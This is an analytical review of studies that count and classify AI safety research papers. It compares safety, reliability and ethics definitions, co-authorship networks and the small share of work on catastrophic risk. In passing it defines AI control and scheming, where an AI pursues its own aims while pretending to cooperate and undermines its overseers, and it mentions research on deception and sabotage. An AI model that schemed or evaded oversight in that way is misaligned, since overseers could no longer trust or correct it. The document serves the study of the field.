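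Silva and Oduro found that by 2025, research on attacking or constraining models had become more common than research on understanding them. The first kind grew from six of 34 papers in 2020 to 60 percent of safety papers in 2025, while interpretability and monitoring fell from 56 to 33 percent. They connect the change to the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers new systems to attack and defend. Over all six years, 94 percent of safety papers used automated measurements as evidence, about 1 percent studied people, and only 11 percent mentioned harm to people or social groups. In both studies, the subdomains most closely tied to catastrophic risk are very small.

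### Who writes conference safety papers

The Tracker also searched the full text of safety papers for mentions of safety organisations, fellowships and funders from a list. It looked at authors' affiliations on the first page and at the acknowledgements. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a passing mention.

About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a link to a listed organisation or funder. In 2019 it was five of nine papers. Across all years before 2026 it was about 450 of 1,350, or a third, and in 2026 it was 150 of 954, or 16 percent. (Another 45 papers from 2026 are missing because their titles had changed and the Tracker couldn't find the full text.) Specialist organisations are therefore producing more papers, but most of the growth has come from researchers with no visible link to them.

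The Tracker's developers estimate that the search missed about 10 percent of affiliations. Correcting for this would raise the 2026 figure only from 16 to about 17 percent. Organisations missing from the list could be a bigger problem. If many of them are newer groups, the figures will understate specialist involvement most in recent years. A paper without a link may also come from university researchers who care a great deal about safety but have other funding.

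The ranking of organisations depends on how the Tracker assigns credit. When it credited each paper to the organisation that led the work, the top three were:

- MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, with 48 papers
- Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46
- Google DeepMind, with 42

A company received this credit only if its own staff led the paper, but a fellowship could receive it for being mentioned in the acknowledgements. The rules were also looser for Mila than for companies. When the Tracker counted papers with at least one author from an organisation, Google DeepMind had 107, OpenAI had 74 and Anthropic had 51.

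Authors thanked Open Philanthropy far more often than any other philanthropic funder. They credited it in 120 papers, only about 5 percent of those searched, compared with ten for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute. These figures measure how often authors credit a funder, not how much money it gave.

### How independent are the two studies?

All 17 of the Tracker's subdomains appear among the 19 that Silva and Oduro use. One of the other two covers evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, and the other covers outside audits. The main classes have similar names. Both studies use the terms "frontier" and "misalignment" to describe their safety class, and both combine truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI in a single class. Silva and Oduro's second prompt gives up to three points for motivation, two for methodology and two for evaluation, for a maximum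 of seven, the same as on the Tracker's scale.

Silva and Oduro do not cite the Tracker. They say they adapted their safety subdomains from two published research agendas, one by Anthropic and one by an international group of scientists.

Some of the overlap could come from a common source, because many of the labels were already in use. Mentors' profiles in MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* have the tags "Control", "Model Organisms", "Red-Teaming" and "Scheming & Deception". MATS's *Luca Righetti, Seth Donoughe* has the tags "Biorisk" and "Safeguards", and MATS's *Summer 2026* lists "Strategy & Forecasting" and "Policy & Governance" as research tracks. These tags and tracks account for eight of the 17 labels, and others, such as "interpretability", are standard terms.

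The names of the main classes are harder to explain this way, because "truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI" is an unusual combination. The two codebooks are probably related. One may draw on the other, or both may draw on an earlier text, but the published evidence doesn't show which. If one does derive from the other, it is not a simple copy, since Silva and Oduro added a motivation gate and the studies differ on the early papers.

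Two studies with similar definitions can show that a method gives consistent results, but not that the definition is good. The choice of model seems to matter less than the definition. Silva and Oduro's screening prompt would have kept 12.5 percent of all papers as safety or ethics when run with Gemma, compared with 12.1 percent with DeepSeek.

A comparison with Roytburg and Miller shows how much the definition of safety matters. Their study used a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a broader definition that includes robustness and explainability. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers across the two studies. Silva and Oduro's screen gave the same label to 81 percent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as ethics, but to only 27 percent of those classed as safety. It put most of the other safety papers under reliability or general machine learning. With this much disagreement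 about which papers concern safety, the two studies could report similar totals only by coincidence.

### Abstracts, prompts and shared mistakes

Both studies classified papers from titles and abstracts, and Silva and Oduro limited this text to 2,000 characters. This method misses a safety motive explained only in the introduction, and a mention of safety in the abstract may help a paper qualify even if the rest barely discusses it. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* identified each paper's topic from the first 4,000 characters of the full text, which usually include some of the introduction. Silva and Oduro plan to reclassify some of their papers from the full text, which would show how much the shorter input affects the classifications.

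Results can also change with the wording of the prompt. The Tracker's developers revised their prompt until the classifications fitted their criteria. Without a separate set of labelled papers, it's hard to know whether the revisions improved the results in general or only fixed mistakes the developers noticed. The developer of *The Guardrail*, another website that uses prompts to find safety research, reports both false positives and false negatives and is still changing the prompts.

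A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Silva and Oduro ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in the output, so a borderline paper might pass the gate on one run and fail on the next. They compared DeepSeek with Gemma but did not report a second run with DeepSeek, which would have measured this variation.

Neither study measured precision or recall on a random sample labelled by people. Silva and Oduro's human check could not find mistakes that DeepSeek and Gemma shared. Such mistakes are plausible because both models used the same codebook. If one of its rules is unclear or misguided, both models will make the same error, and their agreement will look like accuracy. CSET has tested its own prompt-based classifiers on labelled random samples, so a better check is practical.

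Both studies also cover only papers in the main programme of a conference, leaving out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that peer review is too slow for many people in the field, and that researchers who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to spend time writing papers. Because the conferences may miss much of what specialist safety organisations do, the Tracker's developers present their results as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research.

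## Where studies draw the line between safety, reliability and ethics

Any definition of safety has to deal with papers that could equally belong to a neighbouring field. Silva and Oduro recognise two such fields. Reliability covers whether ordinary models give dependable and explainable results, and ethics covers harms that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Toner and Acharya, Roytburg and Miller, and ETO draw the lines differently. All four groups have published rules detailed enough to compare.

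### Six hard cases

The table applies each set of rules to six cases. The last is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that set much of the field's early technical agenda. The verdicts follow from the written rules, but a classifier or language model may have treated a similar paper differently.

| Case | Toner and Acharya (CSET) | ETO | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro |
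|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers that make a vision system misread a stop sign | Safety | Safety | Safety | Reliability |
| Telling an applicant why a model refused a loan | Probably safety | Safety | Unclear: safety or ethics | Ethics |
| Social bias in a chatbot | Not counted | Safety | Ethics, but unclear if the paper offers a remedy | Ethics, with exceptions |
| A robot that learns from demonstrations | Safety, as a borderline case | Unclear | Unclear, probably neither | Unclear, probably general machine learning |
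| Features found inside a language model | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Relevant, but outside the main count | Probably excluded | Probably safety | Probably safety |

Interpretability research on features is the only case that counts as safety under all four sets of rules. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a place or a tone of voice.

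The loan case is harder to classify because it is also about understanding a model. Roytburg and Miller list interpretability under safety and transparency under ethics, and their prompt allows only one answer. Silva and Oduro decide by audience and purpose. They count explanations for the people affected as ethics, general insight into how models reason as safety, and most other explanations of ordinary models as reliability. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar difference between the two literatures. Ethics papers raise concerns about explanations that are missing or that people can't act on, while safety papers focus on understanding, monitoring and controlling the model. Silva and Oduro took 344 papers that Roytburg and Miller had filed under explainability and put 45 percent in reliability, 19 percent in safety, 18 percent in ethics and 18 percent in general machine learning.

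ETO counts bias in a chatbot as a safety issue and lists "undesired bias" among its topics. Toner and Acharya's general definition, unintended behaviour in AI systems, could also cover it, but none of the three areas they searched for does. Roytburg and Miller put bias under ethics, but the example of a safety paper in their prompt is a method that makes language models less likely to produce harmful content. A method that stops a chatbot from making racist remarks would therefore fit both their ethics and safety categories. Silva and Oduro make an exception for bias studied mainly as a safety problem of advanced models, for example through red-teaming.

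For a robot that learns from demonstrations, whether a paper counts as safety research under ETO's rules seems to depend on what the paper improves. Inferring a goal that nobody specified and interacting well with people both count, but general gains in accuracy don't. A paper on inferring what the demonstrator wanted would therefore probably count, while one on copying a movement more precisely probably wouldn't.

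Oddly, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is missing from two counts of safety research and probably from a third. ETO probably excludes it because it normally leaves out research agendas and articles that mainly define questions for future work, though it does accept analytical commentary. Toner and Acharya found the paper in their cluster on AI risks and futures, where it was the second most cited work. They judged 41 percent of that cluster's 1,268 papers relevant, just above their 40 percent threshold, but left the cluster out of their main count because too few of its papers were about AI. Roytburg and Miller's corpus starts in 2020 and leaves out preprints, so it doesn't include the paper, although they took their safety keywords from surveys organised around the paper's five problems.

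### The rule with the largest effect

How studies classify work on adversarial examples, such as the stop-sign case, affects their counts the most. Under Silva and Oduro's rule, this work counts as reliability when the target is a narrow vision model and as safety when it is a language model or an agent. Most of the robustness papers that Toner and Acharya counted are in a single cluster on adversarial examples.

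If just over a third of that cluster's relevant papers moved to reliability, interpretability would replace robustness as the largest of the three areas. If two-thirds moved, robustness would fall behind reward learning as well. The cluster was assembled before chatbots were common, so the true fraction is probably higher still. Moving the whole cluster would cut the relevant papers by a third and leave these shares:

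| Area | Toner and Acharya's rules | Without the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 44% | 17% |
| Interpretability | 33% | 49% |
| Reward learning | 23% | 34% |

Silva and Oduro's other rules would also shrink the remaining areas. Work explaining narrow models would count as reliability research, and much of the robotics work would count as general machine learning.

The rule exists because both safety and ethics researchers claim this middle ground, and a separate class keeps generic reliability improvements from being counted as safety work. But the rule also means that a researcher who has spent years attacking image classifiers starts to count as a safety researcher after switching to chatbots, even if the methods stay much the same. This could account for some of the growth in safety papers that Silva and Oduro report, but not most of it, because red-teaming and adversarial robustness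 together make up only a quarter of their safety papers.

Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition count the reliability class as safety. Doing so raises the overlap with Roytburg and Miller's safety papers from 27 to only 58 percent. Another 32 percent of those papers were classed as general machine learning and 10 percent as ethics. Silva and Oduro say the papers in general machine learning use safety words in another sense, citing conservative reinforcement learning, which keeps a system cautious about actions its data barely cover. This example is debatable, because safe exploration is one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

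Roytburg and Miller's validation doesn't settle who is right. They had two people check 120 of their language model's decisions and report a kappa of 0.925 between the two. But 111 matching answers out of 120 gives 0.925 before correcting for chance, so the true kappa must be lower. The check also tested whether people could apply the definition consistently, which they might manage however broad or narrow it was.

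### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Roytburg and Miller wanted to know whether safety and ethics are separate communities as well as separate topics. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025 and linked co-authors. They kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set.

Roytburg and Miller labeled a paper "pure" safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They scored authors the same way across all their papers. The labels therefore depend heavily on vocabulary.

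Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations are within one camp. If authors chose partners without regard to camp, the figure would be about half, so the separation looks large. They describe these as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side, but their definitions make that impossible. If a paper that two co-authors share matched only safety keywords, neither of them can work exclusively on ethics, and if it matched both safety and ethics keywords, neither can work exclusively on either. Someone who works exclusively on safety could therefore never have written with someone who works exclusively on ethics, yet about 17 percent of the collaborations are between the two camps.

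The calculation must have assigned mixed authors to one side or the other. Mixed authors make up 51 percent of the authors in the network, compared with 27 percent who are pure safety and 22 percent who are pure ethics. The 83.1 percent is better understood as the share of collaborations in which both people lean the same way.

Co-authors also tend to lean the same way because they share papers. Suppose two people write two safety papers together, and each writes one ethics paper with other colleagues. Both lean towards safety, so their collaboration counts as staying within one camp, although each has worked on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffling breaks the connection between an author's label and the shared papers, so it can't detect this effect. A fairer test would label each author using only the papers the pair did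 not write together.

Roytburg and Miller's second network avoids the problem. It links papers that share an author and labels each paper from its own title and abstract. In this network, 71.2 percent of links join papers with the same label, compared with about 52 percent expected by chance. The separation is still clear, but much weaker than in the first network. Only 46.5 percent of the links from safety papers lead to other safety papers, and the rest lead to ethics papers. Prolific authors strongly influence these figures, because someone with ten papers creates 45 links and someone with two creates one.

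### Bridges between the camps

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. They found that 58.0 percent of these chains run through the best-connected 1 percent of authors, and concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The table compares that share with two baselines, one that shuffles the safety and ethics labels but keeps the network, and one that keeps each author's number of co-authors but changes who those co-authors are.

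| Share of cross-camp chains through | Observed | Shuffled labels | Rewired network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled, the top 1 percent still carry 52.9 percent of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the network as a whole, in which a few people have very many co-authors. The remaining 5 percentage points are statistically significant but small.

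Roytburg and Miller call the bridges fragile because the top 1 percent's share drops to zero once the 100 best-connected authors are removed. It also drops to zero in both baselines. They also say connections decay far faster than in the baselines, but their own figures show no such difference. The top 5 percent's share falls by about 37 points in the observed network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 in the rewired network.

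The distances between camps are also less striking than they first appear. The next table gives the percentage of author pairs linked within a given number of co-authorship steps.

| Steps | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, a safety author is more likely to reach an ethics author than two ethics authors are to reach each other. Ethics authors seem to have few connections to anyone, including each other. Roytburg and Miller stress that 16.9 percent is below the 21.5 percent expected with random labels. But if the table covers the 1,233 pure safety and 1,003 pure ethics authors, shuffling labels among them alone would give about 18.6 percent. The 21.5 percent baseline probably includes authors who work in both fields, and they may have more co-authors. Most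 of the reported gap would then come from leaving those authors out.

These results suggest that researchers moderately prefer to work with people on their own side. They don't support the claim that the two sides are almost separate, with only a few fragile links between them. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship can't show whether people read and use each other's work.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to measure how similar the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers were to those of 1,770 ethics papers. They found that the two sets have become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the average ethics paper, but they warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound the same. They counted everything from two ethics conferences as ethics papers, so their border between the fields differs from all four in the first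 table. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that the division into two camps is an inaccurate model of how people think about AI. The large share of mixed authors fits their view.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers for *Studying People to Study AI* and found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than those in governance or in sociotechnical research, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it. Still, 77 of the 93 identified with more than one research area. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, so the field as a whole is probably less mixed.

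### Harm to people in safety papers

Silva and Oduro compared the harms each field writes about. They counted an abstract as mentioning harm to people or social groups if at least one sentence did so. They found that 11 percent of safety abstracts (246 of 2,182) mention such harm, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts (3,286 of 4,226).

Much of this gap follows from the definitions. Ethics papers are defined as being about harm to people and groups, so a high figure for them is almost guaranteed. Silva and Oduro also excluded catastrophic risk and generic "harmful content" from harm to people, so a safety abstract that warns only of human extinction counts the same as one that mentions no harm at all.

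Differences within safety are more informative, because the same rule applies to every paper. Silva and Oduro found mentions of harm to people in 2 percent of interpretability papers, 8 percent of papers on safeguards and 22 percent of papers on red-teaming. The low figure for interpretability is unsurprising, since a paper on a model's internal workings may not concern any particular victim. The figure for safeguards is more surprising, since safeguards exist to stop a model from hurting someone. As the field grew, the overall share barely changed, rising from 10.6 percent in 2020–22 to 11.3 percent in 2023–25.

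The results on race are starker. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and six of those mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. None names Black or African-diaspora communities. By comparison, about 10 percent of ethics papers mention race. Silva and Oduro recognise that their rules produce part of this result, because they send most research on social bias to ethics. They therefore offer three measures that they describe as independent of the class labels:

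- how often safety papers engage with race
- whether abstracts describe racial harm in the language of safety or of ethics
- where research focused on race appears

The first is not independent because it counts only papers that already carry the safety label. The second comes closer to being independent. Of 254 papers focused on race, 245 describe the harm in ethics terms, three use safety terms, alone or with ethics terms, and six use neither. But Silva and Oduro looked for race only in papers they had already classed as safety or ethics, and all but two of the 254 were in the ethics class. A paper on a speech recogniser that fails for Black speakers would be missing if they had classed it as reliability.

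The third measure depends least on the labels. Three ethics conferences published 55 percent of the papers focused on race but only 2.5 percent of the corpus. The four machine-learning conferences published 12 percent of the papers on race and 76 percent of the corpus, while language-processing conferences published 33 percent of the papers on race and 21 percent of the corpus. Research on race, however it is labeled, is therefore rare at the conferences where most safety papers appear. The missing reliability papers could change these figures somewhat, but only a very large number of them would remove the imbalance.

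Silva and Oduro cite a handful of studies which found that toxicity filters, and in one case alignment training, work badly for racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Safety researchers use both methods to make chatbots less harmful. The studies describe the problem as bias, and Silva and Oduro's rules classify them as ethics. Under ETO's definition, they would all be safety research.

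Silva and Oduro interpret the pattern through the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white, bourgeois man, as if he stood for all of humanity. On this reading, whether a harm counts as "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who is harmed. The counts are consistent with that explanation but don't rule out more practical ones. In Bo and colleagues' survey, researchers rated lack of time as the greatest barrier to studying people, followed by lack of funding. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another couldn't run a $300,000 study after losing a grant. Technical researchers also placed less value on studies of people, relative to other methods, than sociotechnical researchers did. Cost and training could explain why safety papers rarely study people, but they explain less well why the abstracts rarely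 mention people.

### The case for a broad definition

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. They say that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but act as if the field were mainly about catastrophes caused by future systems, which makes work on bias, privacy or misinformation seem marginal.

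They think the line matters because it affects who gets funding, whom researchers read, and which experts politicians invite to discuss AI safety. A broad definition would let people compare all efforts to reduce harm on their merits. It would also reveal connections that the current line obscures. For example, testing a chatbot for hate speech and testing it for help with dangerous chemicals both check whether it can produce harmful output.

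Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reach a similar conclusion by considering the practical effects of tying safety to human extinction. This link may put off people who work on safety for other reasons and lead the public to think the field ignores everyday problems. People who doubt the predictions of extinction may also resist useful safety measures. But the two pairs disagree about what should unify a broad field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh present AI safety as a continuation of older safety engineering, whereas *What Is AI Safety?* lists that idea among the trends that conflict with its definition.

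Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would be hard to use for counting, because it depends on researchers' motives. ETO's definition is also broad, but it mostly depends on subject matter, which a reader can judge from an abstract. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also include privacy research, most of which ETO leaves out.

### The case for a narrow definition

The main argument for a narrow definition is the scale of the harm. Extinction would be permanent and affect everyone, so advocates of this definition think preventing it deserves its own field. Silva and Oduro quote the physicist Max Tegmark, who said in 2023 that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said bias and discrimination were a less serious threat than the possibility of machines replacing people as the leading intelligence.

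Advocates of a narrower field also make a practical case for it, which Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument". Engineers can find calls for justice or inclusion too general to turn into changes to a model. In a narrower field, researchers can set technical problems and check whether they have solved them. Narrow counts are also more useful to people worried about losing control of AI, because a total that includes credit scoring and image recognition can grow quickly while the work they care about does not.

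Critics reply that attention to unlikely disasters takes money and talent away from harms that are already happening, often to people with little power. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument". The argument from scale doesn't fully answer it. Extinction would be worse than these harms, but whether an extra researcher would prevent more harm by working on it also depends on how likely it is and how much the research would help. The severity of catastrophic risks also doesn't require a narrow definition of "safety", since a broad field could still put them first.

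Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition for their count, despite criticising it, because it is already influential. Leading AI companies have published frameworks listing the risks that would make them add safeguards or stop work on a model. Silva and Oduro note that these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. In most of them, discrimination would not trigger either response, however widespread it was. Two exceptions are Nvidia's, which requires an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

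## How much published safety research concerns catastrophic risk

Little published safety research concerns the catastrophes that AI companies' safety frameworks focus on. In two counts from 2026, the subjects most closely tied to such catastrophes made up 4.3 and 1.3 percent of safety papers at major conferences. Those figures leave out a lot of related work, since some researchers study other subjects because they fear a catastrophe, and others study these subjects but publish in venues the counts didn't cover.

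### CSET's cluster on risks and futures

Toner and Acharya left a cluster on AI risks and futures out of their main count because they required at least half of a cluster's papers to be about AI. The cluster includes philosophical work on AI risk and superintelligence, a small amount of technical safety research, and less relevant papers on the nature of intelligence, public opinion and futurism. They estimated that about 520 of its 1,268 papers were relevant to AI safety. These would make up 4 percent of the total if added to the relevant papers in the eight main clusters. The requirement is especially likely to exclude work on this subject, because much of the literature is philosophy or futurism.

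The cluster's most cited work by far is Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted that machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence within a few decades. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes next, followed by two more books, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Toner and Acharya suspect that many papers cite Moravec only for his paradox, the observation that abstract thought takes less computing power than seeing or walking. A paper can therefore be in this cluster without having anything to do with catastrophe.

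The 520 papers are a poor measure of catastrophic-risk research for other reasons too. Toner and Acharya judged relevance to AI safety in general, not to very large harms. Technical work on losing control of AI could also be in the reward-learning clusters, or in clusters the search missed. The cluster does show that by 2021 these risks had a separate literature, whose authors cited each other and a few well-known books. It had grown steadily since 2010, without the sudden rise around 2017 that Toner and Acharya saw in robustness research.

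### Four small subdomains

Four of the subdomains used by both the AI Safety Research Tracker and Silva and Oduro directly concern catastrophic risk. Control is the study of how to get useful work from an AI system that may be trying to undermine its overseers. Scheming is when a system pursues its own aims while pretending to cooperate. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack. Biological risk covers AI systems helping people make pathogens.

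| Subdomain | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 101 of 2,328 (4.3%) | 28 of 2,182 (1.3%) |

Safety papers on catastrophic risk make up about one in 550 of all accepted papers in the Tracker and about one in 2,500 in Silva and Oduro's study.

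The two studies agree closely on how many safety papers there are, but the Tracker finds more than three times as many on these four subjects. Part of the reason must be that it includes 999 safety papers from 2026, a year Silva and Oduro left out. Its developers note that work on dangerous-capability evaluations and scheming grew from almost nothing at conferences. But for the extra year to explain the whole gap, the share of safety papers on the four subjects would have to have risen more than sixfold in 2026. If 1.3 percent of the Tracker's earlier safety papers were on these subjects, as in Silva and Oduro's study, they would account for only 17 of its 101 papers on them. The other 84 would be from 2026 and would make up 8.4 percent of that year's safety papers.

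The seven conferences that Silva and Oduro covered and the Tracker didn't can't explain much either, even if research on these risks is rarer there. If all 28 of their papers on these risks came from the three conferences that the studies share, and those conferences supplied about 1,320 of their safety papers, the number the Tracker found there for the same years, the share at those three would still be only 2.1 percent.

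The rules for assigning subdomains probably matter more. Dangerous-capability evaluations account for 44 of the 73 papers in the difference between the two totals. One of Silva and Oduro's two extra subdomains, with 91 papers, covers evaluations of harm and trustworthiness. A paper that tests a model for several kinds of harm would fit well there. The Tracker's model had no such category and may have put similar papers under dangerous capabilities because that was the nearest label with "evaluation" in it.

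Each count also gives a paper only one main subdomain. A study that attacks a model to see whether it will lie could count as red-teaming or as research on deception. Silva and Oduro let their model assign a second subdomain, but their table uses only the first.

Silva and Oduro's motivation gate is unlikely to have lowered the share of papers on catastrophic risk. Safety is rarely a side note in papers on scheming or bioweapons, so the gate should have raised their share, if it changed it at all.

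The gap most likely comes from both the newer papers and the different evaluation categories. The Tracker's list is public, so anyone could remove the 2026 papers and see how much of the gap remains.

### From few papers to neglect

Silva and Oduro write that the catastrophic risks behind the field's public case are "almost absent from its peer-reviewed output". They found this surprising, given how central these risks are to the people who made AI safety prominent. It is tempting to go a step further and conclude that safety researchers neglect the very catastrophes they warn about. That conclusion needs all of the following to be true:

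1. The language models put papers in the right subdomains.
2. Research motivated by catastrophic risk falls into the four subdomains.
3. Conference papers are a fair sample of safety research.
4. The number of papers on a subject reflects how much work people do on it.
5. The amount of work is small compared with what the problem requires.

We can check all but the last of these. The last depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much research could do about it, neither of which we can learn by counting papers.

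The labels have had only a weak test. Silva and Oduro's two models agreed on a paper's subdomain group 85 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.83, which is high. But control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk are all in the same group, along with safeguards and general evaluations of harm, so the models could disagree about the subdomain of every paper on scheming and still agree on the group. Only 28 of the group's 259 papers are in the first four subdomains. If ten of the other 231 belonged there, the count for those four would rise by more than a third.

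Even so, correcting the labels within this group could raise the share from 1.3 percent to 12 percent at most, and only if all 259 papers counted, including every paper on safeguards. A much larger share would require counting papers on other subjects.

### Does a paper's topic show its motive?

Interpretability is the largest subdomain in both studies, and the one where it is hardest to tell whether research concerns catastrophic risk. A researcher might study how models work inside because they expect future systems to hide their intentions, because they want a better image classifier, or just out of curiosity.

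Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, lists papers on a range of problems. "Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability" uses knowledge of a model's internal workings to make it treat people more fairly. "Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs" is about how to test a method for catching an AI that deceives people. Research on either problem might use the same techniques, so a model that labels papers by technique could group them together.

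Older work is no easier to categorize. The most cited paper in Toner and Acharya's interpretability clusters is *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), with more than twice as many citations as the next. It introduced a way to see what happens in the inner layers of networks that classify images. That subject doesn't suggest a concern about catastrophe, although people who do worry about catastrophe have since built on the same line of research.

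Silva and Oduro's safety label is an especially poor guide to the motive behind interpretability papers, because their rules count general insight into how models reason as safety, even if the model is a toy. The motivation gate doesn't help much, since abstracts often contain little evidence of motive. In 37 percent of safety papers, the abstract describes no harm of any kind.

The Tracker's developers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but left the score out because they found that language models judge this badly and that human judgements can contradict each other. Their scale for how central safety is to a paper can't replace this score, since a paper can be entirely about safety and have no bearing on human survival.

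*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, by Riedel and Deibel, covers research motivated by the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. It excludes papers that would probably have been written even if nobody were concerned about the safety of such systems. A paper doesn't have to mention transformative AI, because authors sometimes leave it out for the sake of appearances. But being useful for TAI safety isn't enough for inclusion. Riedel and Deibel say that papers on adversarial examples, motivated by better performance or near-term safety, would otherwise have flooded the database.

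This test is close to what people mean when they ask how much research is "about" catastrophic risk, but it requires guessing what authors would have done in a different world, and Riedel and Deibel admit that judging motives is subjective. An outsider reading only an abstract would struggle to apply it. Knowledge of the people and organisations involved would help. Toner and Acharya drew on such knowledge when they said they knew individual researchers who studied reward learning because goals are hard to specify.

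Without such a test, the share depends on which subjects one counts. The next table starts with the four subdomains and adds others in steps. The second row adds scalable oversight, monitoring, agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) and model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them).

| Subdomains counted as catastrophic-risk research | Tracker | Silva and Oduro |
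|---|---|---|
| The four subdomains | 4% | 1% |
| Also scalable oversight, monitoring, agent foundations and model organisms | 15% | 9% |
| Also interpretability | 43% | 44% |
| Also alignment training | 63% | 62% |

The bottom two rows surely overstate the amount of research motivated by concern about catastrophe, because they include work such as alignment training, which companies also do to make chatbots pleasant to use. The top row almost certainly understates it. If just one interpretability paper in ten would not exist without that concern, adding those papers to the four subdomains would raise the Tracker's figure from 4.3 to 7.2 percent and Silva and Oduro's from 1.3 to 4.8 percent. If the share were one in four, both figures would be at least 10 percent.

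The total also wrongly includes some papers, but this error can't be as large. A paper on deception might be about chatbots that flatter customers, and a team might test a model's hacking skills because the team sells security software. Removing such papers could lower the total by at most 101 in the Tracker and 28 in Silva and Oduro's study, whereas interpretability alone contains hundreds of papers that might belong in the total. Inferring motive from topic therefore mostly makes concern about catastrophe look rarer than it is.

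### Research that never reaches a conference

Arb's review gives some idea of what the conference counts miss. It covers technical safety research from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025, including blog posts, and groups it into about 70 research agendas. Arb collected over 3,000 candidate links, used a language model to remove the clearly irrelevant ones, and sorted the rest by hand, keeping 700 to 800.

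The review lists 22 outputs on control in that one year. The Tracker found nine control papers in eight years of conferences, and Silva and Oduro found two in six. These counts are not fully comparable, because Arb's entries include short posts and software as well as papers, and some address the broader question of how a company could argue that its system is safe. Even so, the list strongly suggests that the other two counts miss much of the work being done on control.

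Arb's review has six entries on evaluations related to weapons of mass destruction, seven on evaluations of scheming, and 13 on evaluations of other deceptive behaviour. These counts may understate the work on deliberate misuse, because Arb mostly left out misuse and policy. The review defines safety as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended effects.

Companies also publish much of their work outside conferences. Arb lists 21 outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI and six for Meta. The first three lists all include research on deception, sabotage or scheming. Arb also notes that a large part of OpenAI's public safety work is now in its system cards, the long reports released with new models. A count of conference papers leaves out system cards, even those that describe tests for dangerous capabilities.

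Some peer-reviewed work at these conferences is also missing. Silva and Oduro excluded the datasets and benchmarks tracks, where researchers might well submit new tests for dangerous capabilities. The Tracker probably excluded them too, since its paper totals match or nearly match Silva and Oduro's in most years. Excluding these tracks affects evaluations more than interpretability, so it lowers the catastrophic-risk share in both counts.

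Forum posts are a larger omission. For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected, among other material, 707 preprints on AI alignment and about three times as many posts (2,138) from the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work. A post may be only a few paragraphs long, so the ratio exaggerates the forum's share of the research. More usefully, they found that theory tends to appear on the forum and applied research as preprints.

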